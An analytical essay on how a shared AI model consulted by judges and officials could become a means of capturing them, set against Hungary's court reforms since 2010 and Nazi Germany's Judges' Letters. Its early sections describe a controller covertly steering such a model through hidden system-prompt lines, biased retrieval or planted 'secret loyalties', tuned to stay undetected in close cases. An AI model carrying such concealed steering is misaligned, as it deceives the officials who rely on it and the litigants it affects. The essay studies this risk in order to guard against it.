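# Shared AI advisors and the independence of judges and other officials

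## What a shared AI advisor is, and when advice amounts to capture

A shared advisor is a single source of advice, human or artificial, that many officials consult although the law expects each of them to decide independently. A standard legal commentary or a training course that most of a country's judges attend can be a shared advisor. General-purpose AI models are the newest kind, and judges, regulators and civil servants now use them for everyday work. Courts are the best place to study the consequences because lawyers have worked for centuries on what a judge's independence requires, and there is a similarly long history of governments finding ways around it.

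Suppose a ministry wants to cancel a quarry company's licence. The statute allows cancellation for a "serious" breach, and the company failed to file two water-quality reports. A ministry lawyer first asks an AI model whether the cancellation would survive a challenge. The company sues, and the trial judge gives the same model the pleadings and asks for a summary and an outline judgment. On appeal, another judge asks the model whether the trial judge read "serious" correctly. The model gives all three much the same reading of the word, based on much the same precedents. Nobody has behaved badly, but an appeal is meant to give the company a second, separate look at its case, and this one was not fully separate.

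Now suppose somebody adds a line to the model's standing instructions telling it to treat missed environmental reports as serious. That one edit affects the advice that the lawyer and both judges receive, and the company never learns that it was made.

Sharing an AI assistant is already close to ordinary for officials in the United Kingdom. Judges and civil servants in the Ministry of Justice have secure versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as the justice minister Sackman (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Courts*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) had introduced the tool to judges in guidance that April. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) replaced that guidance in October and expanded its warnings about biased training data and false output. Access to Copilot is still far from dependence on it, since a judge may use it to tidy an email and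 never ask it about a case.

### What the model does and who can change it

The models are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text and generate text in answer to a request. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly by the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, lists likely uses by judges, including finding precedents, summarising submissions and evidence, drafting orders and opinions, assessing risk and predicting outcomes.

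An AI tool can influence a judge through searches and summaries as well as through the more obvious route of predictions and recommendations. A search determines which precedents the judge reads. A summary that leaves out an awkward piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, and Satterthwaite concludes that the line between assisting a judge and interfering in the decision is extremely hard to draw in practice. Timing probably matters as well. The Consultative Council of European Judges' *Moving forward* (2023), an opinion from a Council of Europe advisory body, describes software that assesses the merits of a case so that judges can evaluate their own conclusions. Judges who use it that way already have a conclusion to defend, but if they consult the software first, they start from its conclusion.

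A shared advisor's controller is whoever can change what it says. This may be its supplier, its owner, or a government with power over either. The controller can make the change in four main places.

- Training sets the model's general dispositions. A developer chooses the texts, then rewards some kinds of answer over others. Changes at this level are expensive and hard for an outsider to read off the finished model.
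- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model and that users normally do not see. Anyone with access can rewrite it in minutes.
- Many legal tools search a database and pass the results to the model. Whoever picks the database and ranks the results can bury a precedent without touching the model at all.
- Updates replace one version of the model with another, often under the same product name, so that the answer a judge tested in March may differ from the one the judge gets in June.

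A developer in one country may train a shared advisor's model, while a legal publisher supplies its sources and a ministry's technology department writes its instructions. In *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence*, Gentile argues that under EU law, executive or legislative influence over data centres, training data or the algorithm's design would cast doubt on a court's independence. Gentile adds that using a provider outside the EU could allow surveillance and control by a foreign state.

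Procurement can make the chain between supplier and judge even less clear by adding an office of the executive to it, though buying a licence gives a ministry no power over the AI's answers. In a written answer a month before the one about Copilot for all judges, Sackman said that the Judicial Office, which supports the judges but belongs to the Ministry of Justice, had bought 300 Copilot licences for senior judges, including the Lady Chief Justice.

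### Independence, and the guidance it permits

Judicial independence protects the people who come before the court. The Council of Europe's *Judges* (2010), a recommendation to its member states, defines the purpose of independence as guaranteeing everyone a fair trial, decided on legal grounds alone and without improper influence. A judge therefore cannot waive it. When a judge relies on an advisor that someone else is steering, the litigant loses some of that protection, even if the judge is happy with the arrangement.

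European law protects judges from other judges as well as from governments. The Council of Europe calls this internal independence. It says that superior courts should not tell a judge how to decide an individual case, except through appeals and similar legal procedures, and that a court's hierarchy should not undermine a judge's independence. Courts should also assign cases to judges using objective criteria fixed in advance.

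Independence does not require judges to think alone. Higher courts set precedents, judicial academies run courses, and sentencing bodies publish guidelines, all to make judges decide more alike. It is hard to explain why these are acceptable when a private suggestion from the court president, the judge who runs a court's administration, is not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hann-Invest* judgment (2024) is the most helpful authority here because the interference it dealt with had a respectable purpose. At Croatia's commercial court of appeal, panels of three judges decided three cases unanimously, signed their decisions and sent them for registration. A "registrations judge", whom the court president had appointed and who sat on none of the panels, refused to register them. The check's official purpose was to keep the case law consistent, but the registrations judge backed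 one of two conflicting lines of decisions in the first case, relied on rulings that came after the blocked one in the second, and cited no conflicting ruling in the third. If a panel kept to its decision, a meeting of the court's judges could adopt a "legal position" that the panel then had to follow, as happened in the third case.

The Court ruled out both devices. The registrations judge's veto had no basis in the legislation, came after the panel had deliberated, and followed no clear criteria. The parties did not know about the veto or the meeting, and could not argue before the people who were influencing their case. The Court still considered consistency a legitimate aim, and accepted that a judge outside the panel may refer a case to a larger panel if this happens before deliberation, legislation clearly sets out the circumstances, and the parties can take part.

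So legitimate guidance has an author whom the law authorises, it is open to view, and a litigant can contest how it applies. Precedent meets that standard easily. Training meets it less directly, which is presumably why the Council of Europe wants an independent authority to ensure that courses are open, competent and impartial. *Hann-Invest* does not settle the status of an AI model, because a model has no veto and cannot return a judgment unregistered. But the Court held that the rules must exclude indirect influence as well as instructions. The hidden line about environmental reports creates the same problem the Croatian litigants had, since litigants cannot answer somebody who is taking part in their case.

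Capture is lasting influence by an outside actor over decisions that the law leaves to independent officials. If a model misreads a statute without any outside actor steering it, and a hundred judges repeat the misreading, that is correlated error, a mistake that several decision-makers make in the same way because they share a source. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects a good deal of it, since one base model may be used both to draft legislation and to write judicial opinions. Kolt's term is "legal monoculture". Correlated error may do as much damage as deliberate steering, but the remedy differs because nobody is trying to keep the error in place.

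Satterthwaite uses "epistemic capture" more broadly, for cases where a supposedly neutral tool imposes a theory of justice by stealth or by accident. The accidental cases are a real worry, but they should be grouped with correlated error until some actor learns of the imposed theory and chooses to preserve it.

### Five conditions

A shared advisor becomes a means of capture when five conditions hold together: many officials use it, they rely on its advice and are swayed by it, whoever controls it can steer that advice, the steering is concealed, and officials cannot easily do without it.

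Reach is the number of officials who consult the same advisor. Kolt argues that legal AI agents will probably be built on a few base models, because the leading ones are notably better than the rest. If so, two courts that buy from different vendors may still share an advisor.

Reliance is how often officials consult the advisor, and pull is how many percentage points its advice changes the probability of a decision. Surveys tend to measure something weaker than either. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44 per cent of judges and other court professionals had used AI for work, while only 9 per cent reported that their organisation had issued guidelines. This shows that court professionals use AI, but experiments are needed to determine whether it changed any judgments.

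Steering means deliberately changing the advisor's output to favour certain outcomes or persons. People would soon notice a model that sided with the government in every dispute, so the controller needs one that gives sound advice in almost every case and is biased only where the law leaves room for more than one answer. The bias can come from a discreet instruction or from a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests that someone has deliberately put into the model.

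Concealment matters because people can challenge steering that they can see. If a ministry published the line about environmental reports, the company's lawyers would attack it in their first filing. Trade secrecy helps a controller hide the steering, and so does the time that checking takes. Satterthwaite points out that judges who repeated the tool's work to verify it would lose the time the tool was supposed to save.

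The last condition makes influence last. A court that can drop a suspect advisor and work normally the next day has little to fear from it. Dropping the advisor gets harder if there are few suppliers, if judges lose the habit of doing their own research, or if they face reprisals for departing from the software's recommendations. Satterthwaite lists all three as risks.

These conditions conflict to some extent. A controller who steers the advice harder gains influence but is easier to detect. Reforms can also weaken one condition while strengthening another. *AI and Judicial Independence* (Popotas 2026) argues that judges who each pick their own AI tools risk "technological capture" by commercial vendors, and proposes a single verified platform under the exclusive control of state judicial authorities. Such a platform could come with audits, disclosure to litigants and a right to challenge,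 which would make hidden steering much harder. But it would also reach every judge and remove the alternatives, so the risk of capture would depend almost entirely on who controls it. The article is inconsistent on this point. It lists justice ministries among the bodies that should have exclusive control, but later insists, more convincingly, that neither the executive nor private vendors may control the tools judges rely on.

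### How many decisions a small pull can change

A rough formula shows why a weak influence might be worth having:

changed decisions per year = judges × cases per judge × share of close cases × share of close cases in which the judge consults the advisor × pull

A close case is one that a competent judge could lawfully decide either way. The formula leaves out other cases on the assumption that a judge would notice plainly wrong advice or an appeal would correct it. Pull here has to mean the difference between the steered advice and the advice the same advisor would otherwise have given, because steering advice towards the ministry gains nothing if honest advice already favoured it.

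Take some invented figures. A country has 2,000 judges who each decide 300 cases a year, or 600,000 in all. One case in ten is close, which leaves 60,000. Judges consult the advisor in 60 per cent of those, or 36,000. Steering shifts the probability of the favoured outcome by 5 percentage points:

2,000 × 300 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 1,800 changed decisions a year.

Now compare appointments, the traditional lever, meaning a particular power that a government uses for capture (others are case allocation, budgets and court administration, the last of which mattered greatly in Hungary). Suppose the government appoints 20 loyal judges to the same courts, and each shifts close cases by 50 points, ten times the pull of the advisor:

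20 × 300 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 300 changed decisions a year.

The government would need 120 such loyalists to match the advisor, and the advisor would still match the 20 appointees if its pull were only about 0.8 points. The inputs are made up, so the sixfold gap is not evidence about any real country. But the reasoning behind the calculation is sound enough, because an appointee influences only their own cases, while an advisor's influence grows with every official who consults it.

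The effect is also hard to detect from inside a courtroom. In this example, each judge consults the advisor in 18 close cases a year and decides an average of 0.9 of them differently because of the steering. If each case is equally likely to go either way, chance alone will typically move a judge's yearly tally by about two, so no judge could notice the effect. Each loyal appointee changes 15 results out of 30, which lawyers would notice within months. The advisor's steering would also show up in pooled data, since 1,800 changed decisions out of 36,000 is far outside chance variation, but only if someone collects the data and has a fair comparison, such as similar cases from before an update.

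The calculation assumes that the controller has a favoured side in every close case. A government that cared about only one close case in fifty would get 36 changed decisions from the advisor and 6 from the appointees, so the ratio would be the same but the totals much smaller. The calculation also leaves out appeals, which may undo some of what a loyal trial judge does but are a weaker check on the advisor if the appeal judges consult it too. And it counts all decisions equally, although a single supreme court ruling can settle thousands of later cases.

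The main limit of this comparison is that a ruler who wants a particular rival in prison does not care about 1,800 decisions. If the rival would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of conviction, a 5-point pull raises it to 55 per cent, assuming the judge consults the advisor at all. One loyal judge with a 50-point shift makes conviction almost certain, provided that the ruler can get the case assigned to that judge. The controller could steer harder for this one trial, perhaps by writing the rival's name into the system prompt, but that would leave evidence in the case that journalists and foreign governments will examine most closely. The judge will probably read the file carefully, too. For a single verdict, choosing the judge is much more effective than advising the judge. A shared advisor would suit someone with a modest interest in many routine disputes, such as a tax authority, a large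 insurer or a ministry that cancels many licences.

Three views remain open on how shared AI advisors affect officials' independence. The first is that they give whoever controls them a new way to capture officials, because no earlier means of influence reached so many officials so cheaply and left so little trace. The second is that they add little to a government's power, because a government able to steer a court's software can usually already appoint its judges and assign their cases. The third, roughly Popotas's position, is that a well-governed shared advisor protects independence, because judges with a tool their own institutions have tested are harder to influence than judges who use whatever the market offers.

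## Hungary: control of judges through appointments and court administration

Hungary is one of the best-documented cases of a government gaining influence over its courts while leaving most judges in place. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 until it lost the election of April 2026. It used the traditional methods of appointments, retirement rules and court administration. The effort those methods required is a standard for judging a shared AI advisor.

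Hungary has about 2,700 judges, according to Népszava's newspaper report *Nem lelkesednek a bírók* (2026). The European Commission (2021) counted 113 district courts, 20 regional courts and five regional appeal courts, with a supreme court, the Kúria, above them. A separate Constitutional Court reviews legislation and, since 2012, court judgments.

### The open changes, 2010 to 2012

Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in Parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone. It changed the Constitutional Court first. Until then, a committee with equal numbers from each parliamentary party had nominated the justices, which in effect gave the opposition a share of the seats. The new majority dropped equal representation and could then choose justices without the opposition's consent (Vincze 2024, *Schrödinger's Judiciary*). In November 2010, after the court struck down a retroactive 98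 per cent tax on severance pay, Parliament barred it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. In 2011, Parliament raised the number of justices from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats.

Parliament also took over the election of the court's president, whom the justices had previously chosen themselves. This mattered because the president decides which justice prepares which case. According to Vincze, the overwhelming majority of the most politically sensitive cases went to the president.

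Parliament next lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012, which forced out roughly one judge in ten. The government said it wanted one retirement rule for the whole public service and a better balance of ages on the bench. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in July 2012. That November the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the government's aims but held that such an abrupt cut was disproportionate and therefore unlawful age discrimination. Parliament then set the retirement age at 65, phased in over ten years. Judges could return to the bench, but those who had run a court got that post back only if nobody else had filled it, and the government kept many of the vacancies it had created.

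Few people outside the courts noticed this at the time, since most of the attention went to András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticised the reforms. Parliament ended his six-year term at the end of 2011, less than three years in, when it turned the court into the Kúria. A new rule required the Kúria's president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, so Baka's 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. The European Court ruled in 2016 that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression. Amnesty International Hungary (2026) reported in a submission to the Council of Europe that the authorities had still not taken the broader steps that the judgment required.

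In Vincze's judgment, Baka's successor, Péter Darák, turned out to care more about professional ethics than about political expectations. In 2019 Parliament changed the eligibility rule again to count service at the Constitutional Court or an international court as judicial experience. This opened the post to András Zs. Varga, a former prosecutor and constitutional justice who had never sat in an ordinary court. Vincze points out that Baka would also have qualified under the 2019 rule.

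### The National Judicial Office

The most useful new institution was the National Judicial Office, which has administered the courts since January 2012. Parliament elects its president. The first was Tünde Handó, a friend of Orbán's wife and the wife of a senior Fidesz politician, though Vincze cautions that such ties do not necessarily mean undue influence. György Barna Senyei succeeded Handó in December 2019.

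The office's president had a decisive say in choosing the presidents of the 20 regional and five appeal courts. These court presidents answered to almost nobody else, and the regional ones strongly influenced the working lives of district judges.

Appointments to the bench looked more constrained, but the office's president could annul the whole competition for a post. Otherwise, the president had to propose one of the three candidates with the most points for experience, examinations and qualifications, and give reasons for passing over the best. Csaba Vasvári, a Budapest judge, twice ranked first for a promotion, and both times the office annulled the competition. The courts refused to review such decisions.

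The office's head could temporarily fill a vacant court presidency without a competition, and the temporary appointee was later often the only candidate for the permanent job. In 2013, three judges applied to run the regional court in Szombathely, a city in western Hungary. Handó annulled the competition and appointed someone else.

The office could also second judges, meaning lend them to another court or a central body, which changes who is available to hear cases in the court they leave and any court they join. A secondment to an appeal court also helps a judge's career, because the senior judges there get to know them before voting on promotions. At first, the office's president could also move cases between courts on grounds of workload. Parliament wrote that power into the constitution in March 2013 but repealed it that September, after criticism from the EU and from the Venice Commission,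 the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law.

### Why a few posts are enough

Hungary has 25 presidents of regional and appeal courts. Together with the heads of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office, they number 27, or about one for every hundred judges.

Vincze argues that so few judges can be enough because a government has no interest in most cases. It cares about elections, media, public procurement, corruption and a few large economic disputes, and most of those cases reach courts in the capital because the central institutions are there. Independent judges can decide the rest, and their independence even helps the government, which needs to look respectable to the EU.

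Vincze argues that a government needs two things to influence the few cases that matter: dull technical rules with a legitimate purpose, and people it trusts in the posts that apply them. It can then intervene at several points.

A case may never reach a judge. Prosecutors form a strict hierarchy and can decline to charge someone, or charge a lesser offence. Parliament can declare a building project of major national interest, which exempts it from the ordinary rules, so there is nothing to litigate.

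Since 1997 each court has had to adopt, in advance, a scheme for allocating the coming year's cases to judges. The scheme allows exceptions for illness, workload, secondments and "other important reasons", and litigants have no remedy against either the scheme or a departure from it. The Kúria lawfully changed its scheme 14 times in 2020. It has since automated allocation, but the lower courts have not had to.

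When a judgment still goes against the government, a more senior body can overturn it. In 2018 the Constitutional Court accepted a complaint from the National Bank against a judgment of the Kúria, although the law at the time gave state bodies no right to bring one. Parliament later legalised the practice. The Kúria also acquired a special chamber that could overturn the decisions of its own panels. The stated aim was uniform case law, a legitimate aim that Croatia's registrations judge also served in *Hann-Invest*. In 2019 and 2020 the Kúria's president could pick the chamber's members case by case. After the Venice Commission objected, Hungary replaced it with two permanent chambers of 21 members each, with cases allocated between them at random. Vincze doubts that this helped much, because few of the 21 will be specialists in any given dispute and the chair can dominate the rest.

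None of these steps requires anyone to instruct a judge. Vincze writes that the people in the key posts "understand perfectly what is expected from them".

### What a court president controls

Much of a court president's work is management. *Court Presidents*, a 2018 comparison of 13 European jurisdictions by Blisa and Kosař, divides the power of court presidents into seven components. Hungarian practice gives examples of nearly all of them.

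- Career power covers promotion, evaluation and discipline. A Hungarian judge earns points towards promotion from a doctorate, study abroad or mentoring, but needs the court president's permission or selection to do most of these things. The court president can also start disciplinary proceedings on vague grounds.
- Jurisprudential power is influence over the case law. The Kúria's president or vice-president chairs the chambers that can set aside the court's own precedents.
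- Administrative power is the housekeeping: rooms, schedules, panels and the allocation of cases. A court president can bury a judge in urgent or bulky files just before an evaluation.
- Financial power includes bonuses, which court presidents reportedly often paid in secret, with only the National Judicial Office to check them.
- Ambassadorial power means representing the court to politicians. In Hungary information travelled both ways, as court presidents passed on the centre's wishes and reported back on their judges.
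- Media power means speaking for the court in public, or choosing not to.
- Ancillary power is a residual category for whatever remains.

In late 2025, several judges faced smear campaigns based on leaked personal data. Their court presidents did not condemn the attacks and instead opened integrity investigations into the judges, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026).

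Blisa and Kosař suggest that politicians like to work through court presidents because outsiders see less of this kind of control and find it harder to fight. A court president also exerts control every week, whereas an appointment or promotion happens only once, and a loyal one can warn the government early if judges are about to revolt. Poland's government also used this method when its justice minister replaced almost 150 court presidents and vice-presidents during a six-month window. Blisa and Kosař found large differences within both eastern and western Europe, so the pattern is not a simple east-west divide. They also warn that a court president's influence depends on more than formal power, including the length of the president's term and closeness to politicians.

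The usual reform is to give these powers to a judicial council, a body made up partly or wholly of judges. In *Court Presidents*, a later study of the same office, Kosař and Šipulová (2024) conclude that the effect has been fairly mild. Court presidents lost formal control of many career decisions but kept the less noticeable ones, such as transfers within a court. They were often the first to regulate new areas of court business. They also know more about their courts than any council does and belong to informal networks of judges, officials and politicians. Kosař and Šipulová add gender as another source of informal power, because court presidents' decisions can strongly affect women's careers. But the same resources allow a court president to protect judges, for instance by warning them early of political interference, so it matters a great deal who holds the post.

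### Did the outcomes change?

The evidence is strongest for the Constitutional Court. Since 2015 the government has repeatedly asked it for abstract interpretations of the constitution on sensitive questions, and Vincze reports that the government always received the answer it hoped for. The court also quashed several Kúria judgments that had gone against state bodies. The record shows that the state lost and then won these cases, but a reversal does not by itself prove that the first judgment was right.

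The evidence for the ordinary courts is more indirect. In the latest survey by the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary, which the European Commission cites, 30 per cent of Hungarian judges believed that cases had been allocated against the rules in the past three years to influence their outcome. That is a high figure for an EU country, and judges are well placed to know. But the survey doesn't measure how many cases were affected, and many of the judges could have had the same notorious case in mind.

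Two judges' careers show the pressure more clearly. Gabriella Szabó, an administrative judge on probation, asked the Court of Justice of the EU in 2018 whether the government's migration rules were lawful. Her appointment was not renewed. Vasvári, the judge with the two annulled promotions, asked the same court in 2019 about the independence of Hungarian judges, including his own. At the Prosecutor General's request, the Kúria declared the question unlawful, and the president of the Budapest regional court began disciplinary proceedings. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that EU law forbids both responses. Vincze concedes that nobody can prove a link between the proceedings and the annulled promotions.

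Neither story shows a changed verdict, but both matter because they influenced other judges who heard about them. Vincze says that many judges learned from Szabó's case, and that ordinary judges avoid judgments they expect the Constitutional Court to overturn. When a judge gives way in advance, there is no reversal to count, so the visible cases probably understate the effect. A proper test would compare similar cases assigned to judges at random and by hand, but poor transparency about how the lower courts allocate cases makes this very hard.

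### The government's case

Orbán's government maintained that the courts were in excellent shape and that its critics were making political complaints in legal language. Its case was stronger than its opponents usually allowed. Almost every measure rested on an act of Parliament. Judges do fall ill, caseloads do become unmanageable, and other countries also have remedies to keep case law uniform. Hungary's judges had largely governed themselves from 1997 to 2010, and the old system of appointments depended on personal connections. Vincze, a critic, describes the points system as more transparent than anything Hungary had used since the Second World War. The courts are also quick. The Commission's 2026 report gives an average of 140 days for a civil or commercial case at first instance, among the shortest in the EU. The former government told the Commission that the law on allocating cases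 in the lower courts needed no revision.

Szabó, a former civil servant, passed through the appointment system and then ruled independently, which suggests that the system did not screen every recruit for loyalty.

This defence does not explain the timing of the changes, even if there were good reasons for each rule taken separately. Parliament changed the qualifications for the top judicial post once when it wanted to exclude a candidate and again when it wanted to admit one. It cut the Constitutional Court's powers when the justices were hostile and gave the court new ones when they were friendly. The defence is much stronger for the great majority of Hungarian judges and their daily work, as one would expect from Vincze's account.

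### How the rules stand in December 2026

Control of judges through appointments and court administration began to weaken before Orbán lost power, because the EU was withholding money. A 2023 reform gave the National Judicial Council a binding say over many of the National Judicial Office's decisions. Judges elect 14 of the Council's 15 members, and the European Commission (2023) expected the reform to counterbalance the office's president. It has had some effect. In 2025 the Council rejected the annulment of two competitions, the secondment of a judge to the state hospital directorate, and the temporary transfer of two judges.

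The new government under Péter Magyar also has a two-thirds majority, and in July 2026 it passed the 17th Amendment to the constitution. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), by three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, describes its effects. A retirement age of 70 ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional justices on 1 September. The Constitutional Court regained its jurisdiction over taxes and finance and the right to elect its own president. Future heads of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office must come from a list of up to three candidates recommended by the judiciary. The lawyers welcome much of this but object that the public had only five days to comment. *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026), a report by the Croatian broadcaster HRT, records similar criticism of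 the rushed election of a new constitutional justice, which some compared to Orbán's methods.

The rules on allocating cases in the lower courts had not improved by the time of the Commission's July report.

Varga and Senyei are also still in office. The amendment allows the Council to start a recall, or judges to start one if the Council does not, and Parliament would decide on it by a two-thirds majority. Népszava's *Még nincs kész terv Varga Zs. András visszahívására* (2026) reported in July, three months after Magyar won the election, that the ministry had not finished the detailed rules. *Nem örülnek a bírák, hogy az új kormány rájuk lőcsölné vezetőik eltávolítását* (Diószegi-Horváth, 2026) reported that judges were not keen on the procedure. They feared that a failed recall would have serious consequences for those who had supported it, because the two leaders, both appointees of the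 previous government, have such wide powers.

In November Amnesty International accused Varga of twice appointing court leaders unlawfully, which the Kúria denied. On 2 December the Council refused to accept Varga's report on appointments in 2025 (Haász 2026, *Bírók kérik az államfőt, hogy vizsgálja meg Varga Zs. András kúriai elnök*). Six of its elected members then asked the head of state to consider seeking Varga's removal. The Kúria replied that they were exceeding their powers (Mohos 2026, *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak*). By 4 December three of Varga's appointees had resigned (Haász 2026, *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András*). Baka, whom Parliament elected head of state in August with 140 votes, must now answer the members' request (Xinhua 2026, *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president*).

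### What each lever needs and leaves behind

The entries below are rough judgments from the Hungarian case, and another country's rules would change some of them.

| Lever | People needed | Time | Legal change | Visibility | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court seats and jurisdiction | Two-thirds of Parliament, then a majority of the justices | Years | Constitutional amendment | High | Votes, amendments, published rulings |
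| Retirement age | A parliamentary majority, then replacements | Months | Statute | High | The statute, vacancies, lawsuits |
| Choice of court presidents | Head of the judicial office and about 25 appointees | Years | One statute at the start | Medium | Annulled competitions, temporary appointments |
| Promotion | Court presidents and senior judges | Years | None after the start | Low, except to rivals | Rankings that do not match the appointment |
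| Discipline and workload | One court president | Weeks or months | None | High for formal proceedings, low for workload | A disciplinary file, or just an uneven caseload |
| Pay and bonuses | One court president | Weeks | None for bonuses, a statute for salaries | Low for bonuses | Payment records |
| Secondment of judges | Head of the judicial office and a willing judge | Weeks | None | Low | Transfer orders |
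| Transfer of cases to another court | Head of the judicial office | Days | Statute | High, since the parties are told | An order naming the case |
| Case allocation within a court | One court president and one willing judge | Days | None, if the rules allow exceptions | Low | An amended scheme and an official reason |
| Special remedies in the top courts | A trusted majority there | Months to set up | Usually a statute | High | Published reversals |

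The table includes salaries because a change in January 2025 tied the pay of the Kúria's judges to their president's. Amnesty International Hungary (2026) called the resulting salaries disproportionately high in a submission to the European Commission.

The measures that took the most political effort and drew the most attention, new statutes and appointments, mostly came first. After that, allocating a case or withholding a bonus took no further vote and attracted little notice. A government that wants this kind of routine control must first pass the statutes and fill the posts, and it needs people it can rely on. Darák disappointed the majority that had elected him. Czinkóczi (2026) reported in *Lemondtak Varga Zs. András emberei a Kúrián* that Varga's appointees resigned once it emerged that he had named them without a competition. Software could reduce this dependence on people, and Poland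 has tried it for allocating cases and China for supervising judges.

The invented figures used earlier illustrate how effective the Hungarian method is when the government cares about relatively few cases. If it cares about 100 close cases a year, and judges consult an AI advisor in 60 per cent of them, an advisor that shifts the chance of a ruling for the government by 5 percentage points changes three results. If court presidents send all 100 cases to loyal judges, and this shifts the chance by 50 points in each, 50 results change. The advisor would change as many only if the government cared about roughly 1,700 close cases a year.

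## Germany, 1942 to 1944: the Judges' Letters

Nazi Germany's justice ministry tried something much closer to a shared advisor. From October 1942 it sent judges across the country confidential circulars, the *Richterbriefe* or Judges' Letters, in which the justice minister, Otto Thierack, praised or criticised real judgments. Judges formally remained free to disagree. The letters are a good example of central advice backed by a dictatorship, but because the regime was far more violent than anything in Hungary's recent history, they are weak evidence of what advice can do alone.

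### What the ministry sent

Hitler appointed Thierack in August 1942. On 7 September Thierack announced the letters to the heads of the courts and the senior prosecutors in a circular, which the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume III, Page 524* reproduces from the Nuremberg trial record. He wrote that he must not tell a judge how to decide an individual case and could only "try to convince him". The letters would present some judgments as models and use others to show how a judge could have reached a better decision. Thierack asked judges and prosecutors to send in suitable cases and promised not to name the judge or the court. He hoped to make the administration of justice uniform "along National Socialist lines", according to another page at the Mazal Library.

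The Wiener Holocaust Library's *Richterbriefe*, a catalogue entry for a microfilm of the series, lists 21 letters between 1942 and 1944. AIM25's *Richterbriefe*, a fuller copy of that entry, reports a circulation of 11,000 sets, of which 10,384 went to the courts and the rest to ministries and party offices. The first letter is dated 1 October 1942, and Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Richterbriefe* dates the fourth to 1 January 1943, so they came out about once a month at first. A German article, *Gelenkte Justiz* (1963), mentions a letter number 26, but 26 appears to be the number of a case in the series.

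The head of each court kept the letters and had every judge sign to confirm he had read them. In November 1942 the justice minister, Thierack, ordered judges to keep the letters locked away and told court heads to drop politically unreliable colleagues from the distribution list. Excluding them was an odd choice because Thierack wanted to persuade judges, and these were the ones most likely to disagree with him.

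The SS Security Service feared a public protest if the letters became known. In a May 1943 report, quoted in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *First Letter to All Judges*, it warned that the courts and the state would lose their legitimacy if people thought somebody was telling judges how to decide. Military Tribunal III, the American court that tried leading Nazi jurists at Nuremberg after the war, held in its *Opinion and Judgment* that a ministry that honestly wanted to help independent judges would have had no reason to hide its advice.

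Defendants never saw the letters to judges, so they could not argue against them. In March 1943 Thierack announced confidential letters for lawyers too, which meant the ministry would be advising both the judge and the defence. Military Tribunal III concluded that the real purpose of the lawyers' letters was to discourage defence counsel from criticising Nazi justice or fighting too hard in political cases.

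### The first letter

The first letter dealt with crimes committed during the blackout. A decree of September 1939 allowed courts to sentence to death anyone who had exploited wartime conditions to commit a crime, however minor, if "sound popular judgment" required it. These were extreme examples of close cases, because a judge could lawfully choose either a few years in prison or execution. Thierack pointed out that the law allowed "plenty of leeway".

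He presented four judgments from 1941 and 1942, all by special courts:

- A 19-year-old railway worker stole from a luggage van, mail carts and parcels, 21 times in all. He got four years in prison.
- A 34-year-old metalworker with six previous convictions tore a woman's handbag from her arm in a dark street. The court called this theft and not robbery, because she had been holding the bag loosely, and gave him two years.
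- A 29-year-old repeat offender grabbed at a handbag in the dark but could not pull it free. The court sentenced him to death.
- An 18-year-old with no criminal record beat and raped the wife of a soldier at the front. The court sentenced him to death and his companion to five years.

Thierack approved of both death sentences and condemned the prison terms in the first two cases as too lenient. He wrote that what mattered was that the metalworker had attacked a defenceless woman and made the dark streets unsafe, and that how tightly she held her bag was irrelevant. The lesson for judges was that once they had classed a defendant as a "pest", the decree's term for such offenders, they had to impose a harsh sentence and put deterrence before the defendant's personal circumstances.

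The difference between the sentences in the two handbag cases would be a problem in any legal system. The man who got the bag was sentenced to two years, while the man who tried and failed was sentenced to death. A minister who cared only about consistency could have criticised either judgment, but Thierack criticised the mild one. As in Croatia and Hungary, making case law uniform required somebody to decide which line of cases the others should follow.

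The same letter criticised a judge for ruling in favour of Jews. Berlin's food authorities had fined about 6,000 Jews for trying to collect an extra coffee ration, and 500 of them went to court. In November 1941 Judge Willi Seidel issued a 20-page ruling that they had committed no offence and called the authorities' legal view "fabricated". Thierack replied that even if the judge was convinced the food office had misread the law, he should have waited for higher authorities to clarify it, or at least worded his ruling to protect the office's prestige.

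Another case, reprinted in *Gelenkte Justiz*, concerned inheritance. A Jewish widow's will let her children abroad inherit if they became legally able to do so within ten years. A probate court accepted the will, but the supreme court overturned that decision. Thierack told the other judges that the first judge had erred by treating the Nazi racial laws as something that might one day end. For future cases, he advised them to consult their sense of justice both before and after looking at the statute.

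### Discussing cases with court presidents

The letters covered cases that courts had already decided. For pending cases, the ministry relied on court presidents, following Hamburg's model. Curt Rothenberger ran the appeal court there from 1935. He turned an old local custom of informal meetings into "preview and review" sessions on pending and decided cases (Schott, *Curt Rothenberger*, 2001). By the end he was asking to see almost every case. When a judge departed from what the meeting had agreed, Rothenberger or his deputy called the judge in for a talk.

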